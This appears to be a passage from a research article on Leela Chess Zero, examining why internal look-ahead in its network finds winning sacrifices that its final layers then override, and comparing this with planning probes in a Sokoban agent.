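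The recovery rate is strong evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the forgetting, but it may overstate how often the edit recovers a solution the network had already found. With the same edit, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before. Puzzles reward sacrifices, so any push towards aggressive play should help on them. Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the edit worked only by favouring moves such as captures and checks, and found that it worked better than this would predict. They can't yet explain how the network implements the preference. They found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks, but ran their causal tests on only one.

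The late layers improve play overall. In a tournament between versions of the network cut off at different layers, the version that stopped at layer 13 had an Elo rating of 1670, while the full network reached 2268. The preference for safety probably helps in most positions and fails in the rare ones where a sacrifice wins.

The fault does not come from the teacher. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produced the network's training data on the forgotten puzzles, and it gave the correct move an average of 93.1% of its visits. Training would have pushed the network towards the solution if such positions had come up. When the full engine played with its search switched on, it recovered most of these puzzles quickly:

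| Positions the search may examine | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten puzzles solved | 0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 99.1% |

The search succeeds because it tries the moves and evaluates what follows. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the network's value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move its policy chose. Before either move, the network gave the player only a 21.6% chance of winning on average, compared with 75.6% after the correct move. The look-ahead inside the network was therefore not reflected in its value estimate either. With a model of the rules, one step of explicit look-ahead would usually have been enough to show that the sacrifice was better.

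### What it takes for a plan to guide an action

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning only if its plans influence its actions. In the forgotten puzzles, Leela meets this condition if a plan only has to make some difference to the choice, because cutting the look-ahead lowers the probability of the correct move. But Leela does not meet it if the plan has to decide the choice, because the final layers rank a different move first.

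The weaker reading fits ordinary usage better, since a chess player who works out a winning sacrifice and then loses their nerve has still planned. But this reading is a poor guide to behaviour, because researchers who found the look-ahead and read the correct move from layer 10 would mispredict the network's final move in thousands of puzzles. Evidence that a network can plan doesn't show that its plan decided a particular move, which has to be tested separately for each kind of position.

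This affects how much the Sokoban results can show. When Bush and colleagues edited a route in the DRC's memory, the agent usually followed it, so a stored route can direct the agent. But their probes were trained to predict the agent's later actions. If the DRC formed a working route and then dropped it for an unrelated reason, that route would be counted as a probe error, not as a dropped plan. A better test would compare the routes at each tick with a solver's answer and look for levels where a correct route appears but the agent does not follow it.

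Leela's network does more than recall answers, at least in difficult tactical positions, so a policy distilled from a planner can do some planning when it is run. However, it does not choose moves the way its teacher, the tree search, does. The search can overturn the network's initial preferences based on the results of the lines it examines, whereas look-ahead inside the network is one of several influences on a move's score and can be outweighed by a preference that acts in the last layer.
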